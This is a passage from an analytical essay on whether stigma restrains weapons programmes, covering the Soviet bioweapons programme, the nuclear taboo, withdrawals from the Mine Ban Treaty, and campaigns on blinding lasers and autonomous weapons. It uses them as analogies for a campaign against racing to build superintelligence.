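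The Soviet Union signed the convention and shared responsibility for administering its membership with the United States and Britain. It then expanded its own biological weapons programme. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the most thorough history of the programme, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat within about two years of signing. Biopreparat was a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Military laboratories continued alongside it, and several ministries and the Academy of Sciences contributed. At its height, the programme employed perhaps as many as 65,000 people.

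These scientists prepared anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. They also used new genetic engineering methods to make some bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. The Soviet biological weapons programme was probably the largest in history, and most of its growth came after the Soviet Union had promised not to have one.

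The secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons program first slipped in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was finally able to visit the city and map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

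Defectors revealed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the network. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private. Their experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied having worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered it ended. Russia also agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but these stopped within a few years, and no foreign inspectors ever entered the main military laboratories.

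It is not clear why the Soviet leaders took such a risk. Leading biologists wanted money for modern genetics and could get it by promising weapons. Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the United States was cheating. The United States had in fact stopped its programme, but without inspections it had no convincing way to prove this, and the Soviet Union could hide its own programme.

Stigma probably did more than make the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union never openly threatened anyone with these weapons, and a secret weapon is of little use for deterrence or prestige. Secrecy must have made research slower and more expensive, since scientists could not publish or talk freely with colleagues abroad. When defectors exposed the programme, no Russian leader tried to justify it. Russia had promised to give up biological weapons, so it could admit the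 programme and end it, or keep lying, but it could hardly defend it in public.

But secrecy made the programme more dangerous. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat anthrax patients while the authorities concealed the source of the disease. Stigma that drove AI development into secrecy might do similar harm, because outside researchers could no longer test the systems and employees would find it harder to warn anyone. It would also lower q, so a campaign's success could make it less able to restrain the least scrupulous developers.

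Iraq's biological programme suggests what inspectors might have achieved. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had far-reaching powers to search the country. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but the inspectors discovered that it had imported many tonnes of material for growing bacteria, much more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 the inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents, without the help of an accident or a defector. Iraq revealed much more after a senior official defected that August. The search took four years, even in a defeated country, and few governments would accept one like it in peacetime.

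### A nuclear taboo and 60,000 warheads

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, but the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo also developed. She and Price point out in a joint essay that for about ten years the United States had a virtual monopoly and little reason to fear retaliation. It still did not use the bomb during crises in Berlin, Korea and Indochina.

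The taboo on using nuclear weapons formed gradually. Americans widely supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which followed firebombing that had already destroyed many Japanese cities. When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to make small nuclear weapons as acceptable as any others. When they discussed ending the Korean War, public opinion seems to have held them back more than any material concern. During a crisis over islands held by Taiwan in 1958, officials who thought Dulles too eager showed him how many civilians a nuclear strike would kill. By the Gulf War of 1991, using nuclear weapons seemed out of character, and one senior official reportedly said, "We just don't do things like that."

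Sceptics reply that the United States never faced a situation in which its vital interests depended on using the bomb, so nothing really tested the taboo. Price and Tannenwald concede that this may be true, and that chance, doubts about military effectiveness and an early shortage of bombs also played a part. But they answer that American leaders in the 1950s considered nuclear strikes over much smaller matters, which few of their successors would have done. The taboo therefore probably changed which options leaders took seriously, even if we can't know whether it would have held in a desperate war.

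While the taboo was forming, the two superpowers built nuclear weapons very quickly. The table gives approximate totals from Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010* (2010).

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |

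The taboo against using nuclear weapons did not slow the race to build them. The American arsenal grew about sixtyfold in the 1950s, even as Eisenhower and Dulles found that public opinion would not let them treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1986. The taboo may even have made the weapons easier to keep. Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm against use helped make deterrence legitimate, because a government could say that it owned nuclear weapons only to prevent their use.

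AI companies and governments could make the same argument. If a norm condemned only the reckless use of superintelligence, each of them could claim to be building it responsibly, as a safeguard against someone worse. Campaigners who accepted such a norm as a first step might strengthen the case for racing.

McNamara is more optimistic and argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 institutionalized nuclear taboos, and that dangerous AI could be stigmatized in a similar way. The treaty does restrain states from building nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. However, other measures besides stigma contributed a great deal to this restraint. International inspectors check the nuclear material of treaty members that have renounced the bomb, exporters restrict sales of the necessary equipment, and several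 countries that could have built a bomb rely on American protection instead.

The treaty also allowed five countries to keep their weapons for the time being. Between 1970, when it took effect, and 1986, the combined American and Soviet stockpile rose from about 38,000 warheads to 63,000. The treaty therefore restrained countries that were not yet in the race but did little to slow the two leaders. A similar AI agreement might keep most of the world from trying to build superintelligence while the United States and China carried on.

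The world total has since fallen to about 12,000. Much of the reduction followed treaties under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases. Some came without any formal means of checking, after President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced in 1991 that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. But they acted because the Cold War was ending and they feared that a collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads, not because owning them had become shameful. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons.

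### One country under two treaties

The Soviet Union and its successor, Russia, joined one weapons ban that had no inspectors and another that did. Both chemical and biological weapons already carried a strong stigma when they signed the treaties. The Soviet Union built a larger biological weapons programme after joining the biological convention, which had no inspectors. Under the chemical convention, which had them, Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of weapons.

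Inspections were only part of the reason Russia destroyed its chemical weapons. By the 1990s it was poor and on much better terms with its former enemies, and the United States helped pay for the destruction. Russia had also become more democratic, which made large secrets harder to keep. Yet friendlier relations alone cannot explain why Russia opened its chemical weapons sites but refused, in the same decade, to open its main military biological laboratories. The chemical convention required Russia to admit inspectors, whereas visits to biological sites depended on a separate political agreement that it could let lapse.

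Stigma probably helped make chemical weapons inspections acceptable, but both superpowers built enormous arsenals in the decades before they agreed to inspections. To slow an AI race, delegitimization would have to restrain development while governments are still working out how to verify an agreement, which stigma did not do for chemical weapons.

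## Do these stigmas hold when a state feels threatened?

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia. No member had left before. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these departures the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, meaning a weapons ban intended mainly to protect civilians. Ukraine, which was already at war and could not legally leave, instead declared it was suspending the treaty.

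### Russia's neighbours leave the treaty

The treaty makes leaving fairly easy for a country at peace. Under Article 20, a member sends the UN and the other members a notice with a full explanation of its reasons, and its obligations end six months later. But if the country is at war when the six months are up, its obligations continue until the war is over. A government that wants mines for a future war therefore has to leave before the war starts.

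On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland recommended withdrawing from the mine-ban treaty. They argued that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since their countries ratified it, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The Baltic states' membership ended on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, which expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

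Some of the five governments wanted the weapon more than others. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines but that the region should decide "in solidarity and coordination" (Euronews, 2025). Lithuania's minister said leaving sent a "clear message" about protecting the region's borders. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines.

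The five countries probably found it less embarrassing to leave the treaty together. A country that left alone would have stood out, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, but each of these could point to the other four. Estonia's case suggests that a government can leave out of solidarity even when it sees no military need to. Norms spread in cascades partly because states follow one another, and states may abandon norms in the same way.

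On 6 March 2025, twelve days before the joint statement on mines, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, but its government did not want to rule out a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, said in a press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) that the decision had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty, and warned of a "wider domino effect". She may be right, but fear of Russia could explain both decisions without one having caused the other. No other country had left the cluster munitions convention by September 2026.

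Norway also borders Russia, yet it has stayed in both treaties. It hosted the conference that finished the text of the mine ban, and it led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would have hurt its reputation more. Its border with Russia is also short and far from its main cities, which makes mines less useful there. We can't tell from this comparison whether Norway stayed because of its pride in the treaties or because it had less military need for the weapons.

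### Ukraine tries to suspend its obligations

Ukraine was bound by the Ottawa Convention, which Russia had never joined. Its foreign ministry complained that Russia had gained an "asymmetric advantage" through its mass use of mines since 2022, according to Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*. Ukraine was in the same position as the player in the two-developer example who holds back while the other races and gets the worst payoff in the game.

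Ukraine's government introduced, passed and signed its suspension law within days and without public consultation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). It then told the UN that it had suspended the treaty as of 17 July 2025. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) passed this message on to the other members.

Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state escape a treaty, under narrow conditions, if circumstances have fundamentally changed. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that the article does not apply to armed conflict. The text of the mine ban also weakens Ukraine's argument, because members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, which clearly was meant to include war.

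Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand, Colombia and other members formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At a December 2025 meeting in Geneva, which Ukraine did not attend, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

They were gentler with the countries that had left legally. Abramson reports that some delegations acknowledged those countries' security concerns, and that the meeting's final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The departing governments faced criticism but no material penalty. The loss in standing, k in the two-developer example, was probably small because most critics were friends who also feared Russia.

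Ukraine had also missed its June 2010 deadline for destroying its landmine stockpile, and it still had mines when the full-scale invasion began (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025). Greece missed a similar deadline in 2008. Other treaty members knew about both failures and had years to press for a solution, so a lack of information was not the problem. If Ukraine had destroyed its stocks on time, it would at least have had to find new mines before it could use any.

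### American policy on two banned weapons

The United States never joined either treaty, but for years it avoided most of what they prohibit. The war in Ukraine weakened that restraint before President Trump returned to office.

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells containing cluster munitions. He called the decision very difficult and said Ukraine was running out of ammunition. He had to waive the 2008 limit on exporting cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into cities and to record where it used them. Allies that belonged to the convention banning cluster munitions, including Britain, Canada and Spain, distanced themselves from the decision but did not stop it, and more shipments followed.

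The transfers may continue. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to deliver almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). One of the private companies involved is from Bulgaria, which belongs to the convention. In December 2025 the United States also voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the convention. Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 countries voted in favour, including 25 that don't belong to the convention.

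US policy on landmines has changed with almost every president. In 2014 the Obama administration limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. The Department of Defense dropped that limit in 2020, under the first Trump administration, but kept a ban on "persistent" mines, which do not destroy or deactivate themselves. Biden restored the limit in June 2022.

Then in November 2024 Biden approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, although the United States had suspended exports of them in 1992. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said the Ukrainians needed "things that can help slow down" the Russian advance (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Despite widespread criticism, the administration agreed to a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center. Biden had promised two years earlier to work toward joining the treaty, so a change of party can't explain the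 reversal. The most likely explanation is that a friendly country was losing ground.

The second Trump administration went further when Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden policy in a memo dated 2 December (Department of War, 2025) and introduced interim rules with no geographic limits. Senior regional commanders may now authorize mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and the military will destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, but the interim rules apply until he signs one.

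Even this memo keeps the ban on persistent mines. Any mine that American forces lay must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. Hegseth argues that such mines reduce the danger to civilians, the old American argument for "smart" mines that campaigners rejected in the 1990s. American officials no longer seem to consider all use of anti-personnel mines shameful, though they still seem to accept that it is shameful to leave mines in the ground for decades.

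In March 2026, American mines appeared in a residential area outside the Iranian city of Shiraz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that four munitions experts identified them from photographs as anti-tank mines from the Gator system, which scatters mines from aircraft. This was apparently American forces' first use of landmines in more than two decades. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, but Gator can also deliver anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether American forces had used both types and what the current policy was.

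### What the casualty counts measure

*Landmine Monitor 2026* recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty now has 162 members, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined while the five were leaving. *Landmine Monitor* also found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine, of which only Ukraine belongs to the treaty.

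Casualties are a poor measure of whether governments respect the ban. The count also includes people hurt by other unexploded weapons, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) explains. Many victims step on mines laid long ago, and a few of the mines still in the ground date from the world wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, mainly because people were returning home after Assad fell. But a new minefield along a closed border may hurt nobody for years.

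The type of device is more informative. Homemade mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, about a quarter. But that was three times the number in 2020 and the highest since 2011, which suggests that fighting in places such as Myanmar is adding to the harm from old mines.

Cluster munition casualty counts are better evidence of current behaviour. Mines Action Canada reports that 946 of the 1,063 casualties recorded in 2025 came from attacks and 117 from remnants. Ukraine had at least 927 casualties. The Monitor confirmed recent use by the governments of Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all of which are outside the convention. It could not confirm who used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026. It has not confirmed any case of a member using, making or transferring the weapon since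 joining the convention.

That is a better record than the mine ban's, but the convention has had an easier test because Ukraine, whose war would have tested it hardest, never joined.

### What has lasted

The mine ban changed a good deal in its first 25 years. By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once produced them. In 2025 the Monitor listed 12 producers, and only four of those (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively making or developing them. Open trade in mines between governments had almost disappeared before the American shipments to Ukraine. Members of the cluster munitions convention have no declared stocks left to destroy.

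Destroying a weapon has effects that outlast the promise to give it up. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines, Poland mostly after signing the treaty but before ratifying it. They can still rearm, but doing so is slower and more expensive because they must buy or make new mines. The effects of restraint in AI might not last as long. A company that deleted its most dangerous model would still have staff who knew how to train another, and it could resume quickly unless somebody also dismantled the computers.

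### Would members have held back anyway?

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty use fewer mines than non-members do, but we can't infer from this how much the treaty restrained them, because the countries that joined may have been the ones that needed mines least (a selection problem).

Suppose 160 countries are safe and 40 have dangerous neighbours. In any decade, each safe country has a 1% chance of laying mines and each threatened one has a 30% chance. If all the safe countries join a treaty and all the threatened ones refuse, members will lay mines at one-thirtieth the rate of non-members. Someone comparing the two groups might conclude that the treaty worked, even if it hadn't changed any country's decision.

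George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general version of this objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than those governments would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore be a sign of a shallow agreement.

Researchers can try to correct for selection by comparing members with non-members that had similar reasons to join, but the correction depends on what they measure. For example, Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries which accepted the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting certain foreign payments imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that most of this effect came from which countries chose to accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched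 similar countries with each other and still found an effect. Selection is probably harder to correct for with landmines, because the most important difference between members and non-members is how much danger they think they are in, which is hard to observe.

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) looks at what armies did in twentieth-century wars, including whether they used chemical weapons. He finds that governments tend to answer violations in kind, and that the law restrains them more when both sides have ratified the same treaty. This fits Ukraine's complaint and suggests that a ban may be weakest when a member faces an enemy that never accepted it. An American norm against racing to superintelligence would have the same weakness if China did not share it.

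The withdrawals avoid part of the selection problem because we can compare the same countries before and after the danger increased. Finland and the others gave up mines when Russia seemed less threatening and wanted them back after it invaded Ukraine. That is fairly strong evidence that low need explained much of their earlier restraint. Yet the treaty seems to have constrained them while they were members. They could have secretly built up stocks, which the treaty's weak checks might well have missed, but they left openly before starting production.

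### How firmly the public holds nuclear and chemical taboos

Even if people's objections to landmines gave way under threat, their objections to more terrible weapons might be stronger. Survey experiments test this by giving each group of people a slightly different version of the same imaginary crisis.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a remote part of Syria. The United States could destroy the site with ordinary or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the chance of success with ordinary missiles fell to 70%, about 39% did, and when it fell to 45%, just over half did.

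Most people avoided nuclear weapons when doing so had no drawback, but many favored them once they offered a clear advantage. If the taboo were real, far more people would have refused regardless of the advantage.

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) posed a much harsher moral choice. People read about a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or shock it into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. In the group told that a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56% preferred it to an invasion. In the group told it would kill two million, about 48% did. A third group read about a conventional bombing raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67% preferred that to an invasion. The 11-percentage-point gap between the conventional and nuclear attacks with the same death toll is a rough measure of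 people's aversion to the nuclear weapon itself.

Chemical weapons may be no different, judging by the 1944 survey in which about a quarter of American soldiers supported using gas first. However, those soldiers were answering during a brutal war, so their responses are not directly comparable with those of civilians reading about a hypothetical one.

These experiments have weaknesses as evidence about governments. Members of the public don't order nuclear strikes, and they may answer carelessly because their answers won't kill anyone. Leaders may also worry about allies, retaliation and their place in history, which a short survey question can barely convey. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that Americans were less willing to use nuclear weapons after reading a vivid description of what the weapons do to people. This finding is encouraging for campaigners, who have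 always relied on victims' stories.

Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that public opinion reliably enforces a taboo. Eisenhower and Dulles believed voters would not accept nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons, but a president facing a long war with heavy casualties today might expect the public to accept their use. In an AI race, leaders could tell voters that a powerful system would save their soldiers' lives, and voters who disliked such systems in general might support building that one.

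### Failure under pressure, or a few exceptions?

The withdrawals can be read as proof that stigma fails when security is at stake, since members that had accepted the ban for more than a decade dropped it once they feared invasion. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18 and Lithuania's by 107 to 0, so few politicians seem to have thought that voters would punish them. Lithuania's defence minister presented the decision as a warning to Russia, which a government ashamed of the weapon would be unlikely to do.

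But the withdrawals were also a local response to one unusually dangerous neighbour. The five countries withdrew through the treaty's legal procedure, and *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that the ministers of the four that made the joint statement promised to keep following humanitarian law. Three countries joined the treaty at about the same time, and Lebanon's decision is the most impressive because it has a hostile neighbour and a recent history of war. On this view, the norm survives the withdrawals much as the rule against killing survives an exception for self-defence.

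The departing governments' public explanations are weak evidence for this more hopeful reading. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such explanations as a sign that a norm exists, but the treaty requires a member to give its reasons for leaving. The promises that went beyond this requirement are stronger evidence. Estonia had no legal duty to announce that it didn't plan to use mines, and the announcement somewhat weakened any message to Russia.

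Both readings are partly right. The stigma still influences countries that feel safe, which is most of them, and it affects how frightened governments justify themselves. But it did not stop the governments that felt most threatened from readopting mines. If the norm still holds elsewhere, we would expect countries far from Russia to stay in the treaty. The five that left might also keep their new mines in storage unless they are attacked.

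The leading competitors in AI probably resemble Finland more than countries that feel safe. Officials in Washington already describe losing to China as a threat to national security, so stigma alone would have to work in the conditions where it has been weakest. But Finland can reasonably expect landmines to make it safer, whereas a government that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would have less reason to see building it as self-defence.

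## Which actors and conditions separate successful campaigns from failed ones?

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had survivors, doctors and friendly governments on their side, but so have campaigns that achieved much less. To find out which of these advantages mattered, we have to compare successes with failures. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviewed seven books on activism across borders and wanted more systematic comparisons of this kind. For example, the books described weak agreements that later grew stronger, which suggests that campaigners should accept a weak treaty at first. To be sure of that, researchers would also have to count the weak treaties that stayed weak.

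A campaign can also win a treaty without changing what the weapon's owners do, so we need to look at both results.

### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong enough beam can also destroy a tank's sensors or permanently blind the soldiers inside. Militaries in about thirty countries took an interest in lasers from the mid-1960s onward, but when governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, only a few early versions had reached the battlefield.

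In the 1970s diplomats treated blinding lasers as futuristic and worried more about napalm. Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban in 1986, and between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. Supporters of a ban answered the argument that blinding an enemy is kinder than killing him by stressing that the injury is permanent, that no artificial eye can restore sight, and that most people know enough about blindness to dread it.

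The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, but then adopted its own policy against using them and became a leading supporter of a ban. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a ban in Vienna, at the same review conference that failed to ban landmines. The members and the consensus rule were the same for both weapons, so the forum can't explain the different results. The most likely explanation is that every major military power could do without blinding lasers.

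The ban was also narrow. The United States insisted on a text that covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their range finders and may still attack an enemy's sensors, even if the beam accidentally blinds someone. The ban has no inspections, but the United States, Russia and China have all accepted it.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which began in 2007, copied much of the landmine campaign. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described their injuries, and the Red Cross warned that no health service could cope with the victims of a nuclear attack. The UN General Assembly then opened negotiations by majority vote, so the nuclear powers could not block them. The nuclear powers stayed away, and 122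 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in July 2017.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no NATO member has. Few weapons have better-known victims or a clearer definition, but the governments that own nuclear weapons believe their survival may depend on them, and the campaign has not changed their minds.

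Nine years may be too short a time to judge, since governments agreed to destroy their chemical weapons only sixty-eight years after the Geneva Protocol.

### Autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human commands. The campaign against them is the first large campaign against a use of AI, and it began before most armies had such weapons. Academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and Human Rights Watch published a report on "killer robots" in 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013 and later grew to more than 250 organizations across 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

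Many AI researchers supported the campaign against killer robots. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) cites a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a "military AI arms race".

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention that banned blinding lasers. At its 2021 review conference they agreed to keep talking but did not open treaty negotiations, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reports. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States, which were investing heavily in such weapons. In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", again by consensus, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

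The campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left this forum after one failed attempt. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared* points out that the campaigners against autonomous weapons stayed for about a decade, and lists the pandemic among their obstacles.

Supporters of new rules also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but such resolutions are not binding. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 164 states, including the United States, voted for the first resolution in 2023. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists five opponents, among them Russia and India, and eight abstentions, among them China and Israel. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the full assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024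 to hold consultations in New York. The First Committee passed another resolution by 156 to 5 in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Most governments want some rules, but most of them could not lead a race to build these weapons.

By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons from a draft by the expert group's Dutch chair, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed that month on a text defining the weapons. Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric had called for a legally binding instrument in August, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*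 (2026).

### How the November 2026 conference ended

The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to start before the end of the year. In a video message, he asked delegates to work toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

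Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was then weakened in stages. By Thursday evening the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol", which would have meant a binding text. During Friday night the majority dropped its demand for a protocol, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 all of them had been removed.

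The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for new law, but news agencies described much the same outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

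Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm usually needs the support of a third of all states before it reaches a tipping point. Support for rules on autonomous weapons is well past that level, but AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant countries are those that have the technology. The norm cannot succeed without these critical states.

The majority could now leave the forum, and Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do so. A treaty made elsewhere could have much stronger rules, though Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out. Their absence would matter more than it did for the landmine ban, because a ban on autonomous weapons would protect far fewer people if the main producers ignored it.

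### Why the landmine script fits autonomous weapons badly

Campaigners against autonomous weapons borrowed the argument that the weapon can't tell a soldier from a civilian, which had worked against landmines. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument implies an autonomous weapon is acceptable if it can tell them apart. That was never a risk with landmines, but computer vision keeps improving. Rosert and Sauer would rather put human dignity first, on the view that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, however accurate it is.

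Autonomous weapons are also hard to define because autonomy is a behavior rather than a type of weapon. A drone might follow a pilot's commands for most of its flight and choose its own target only after jamming cuts the radio link. An engineer can identify a mine by examining it, but might have to read a crashed drone's software to tell whether it was autonomous. Surgeons learned to recognize landmine injuries, but an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one.

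The name "killer robots" attracts attention but sounds like science fiction, and opponents of a ban used to say it was too early to discuss weapons that didn't exist. The war in Ukraine has weakened that argument. Both sides have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attacks, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. But armies have also seen how useful such weapons could be. Activists say armies have so far used drones that strike entirely on their own in only a few cases, so the campaign still has few victims to point to.

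Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, favours a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Negotiators would then not have to list which machines are forbidden. But outsiders would find it hard to check compliance, because they would need to know what an operator saw and decided in perhaps a few seconds.

A better argument probably wouldn't have changed the result in November. Russia refused to negotiate at all, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump vowed in his 2025 security strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons.

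### Who makes a campaign work?

Price finds that activists get their authority from expertise, from moral standing and from a claim to speak for the public. Survivors have moral standing that no official can match. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian who lost all four limbs while clearing cluster munitions, became a spokesman for the campaign against them. Autonomous weapons have no survivor of similar fame, and AI researchers have partly filled the gap. They can explain what a machine might do wrong, but not from the experience of being injured by one. The laser ban shows that experts can be enough when governments aren't resisting hard.

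The Red Cross has supported the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, so its support can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Its methods have varied. On lasers, it mostly persuaded officials through expert meetings, and this quiet approach worked for a weapon that they could do without. On landmines, it joined a public campaign for the first time.

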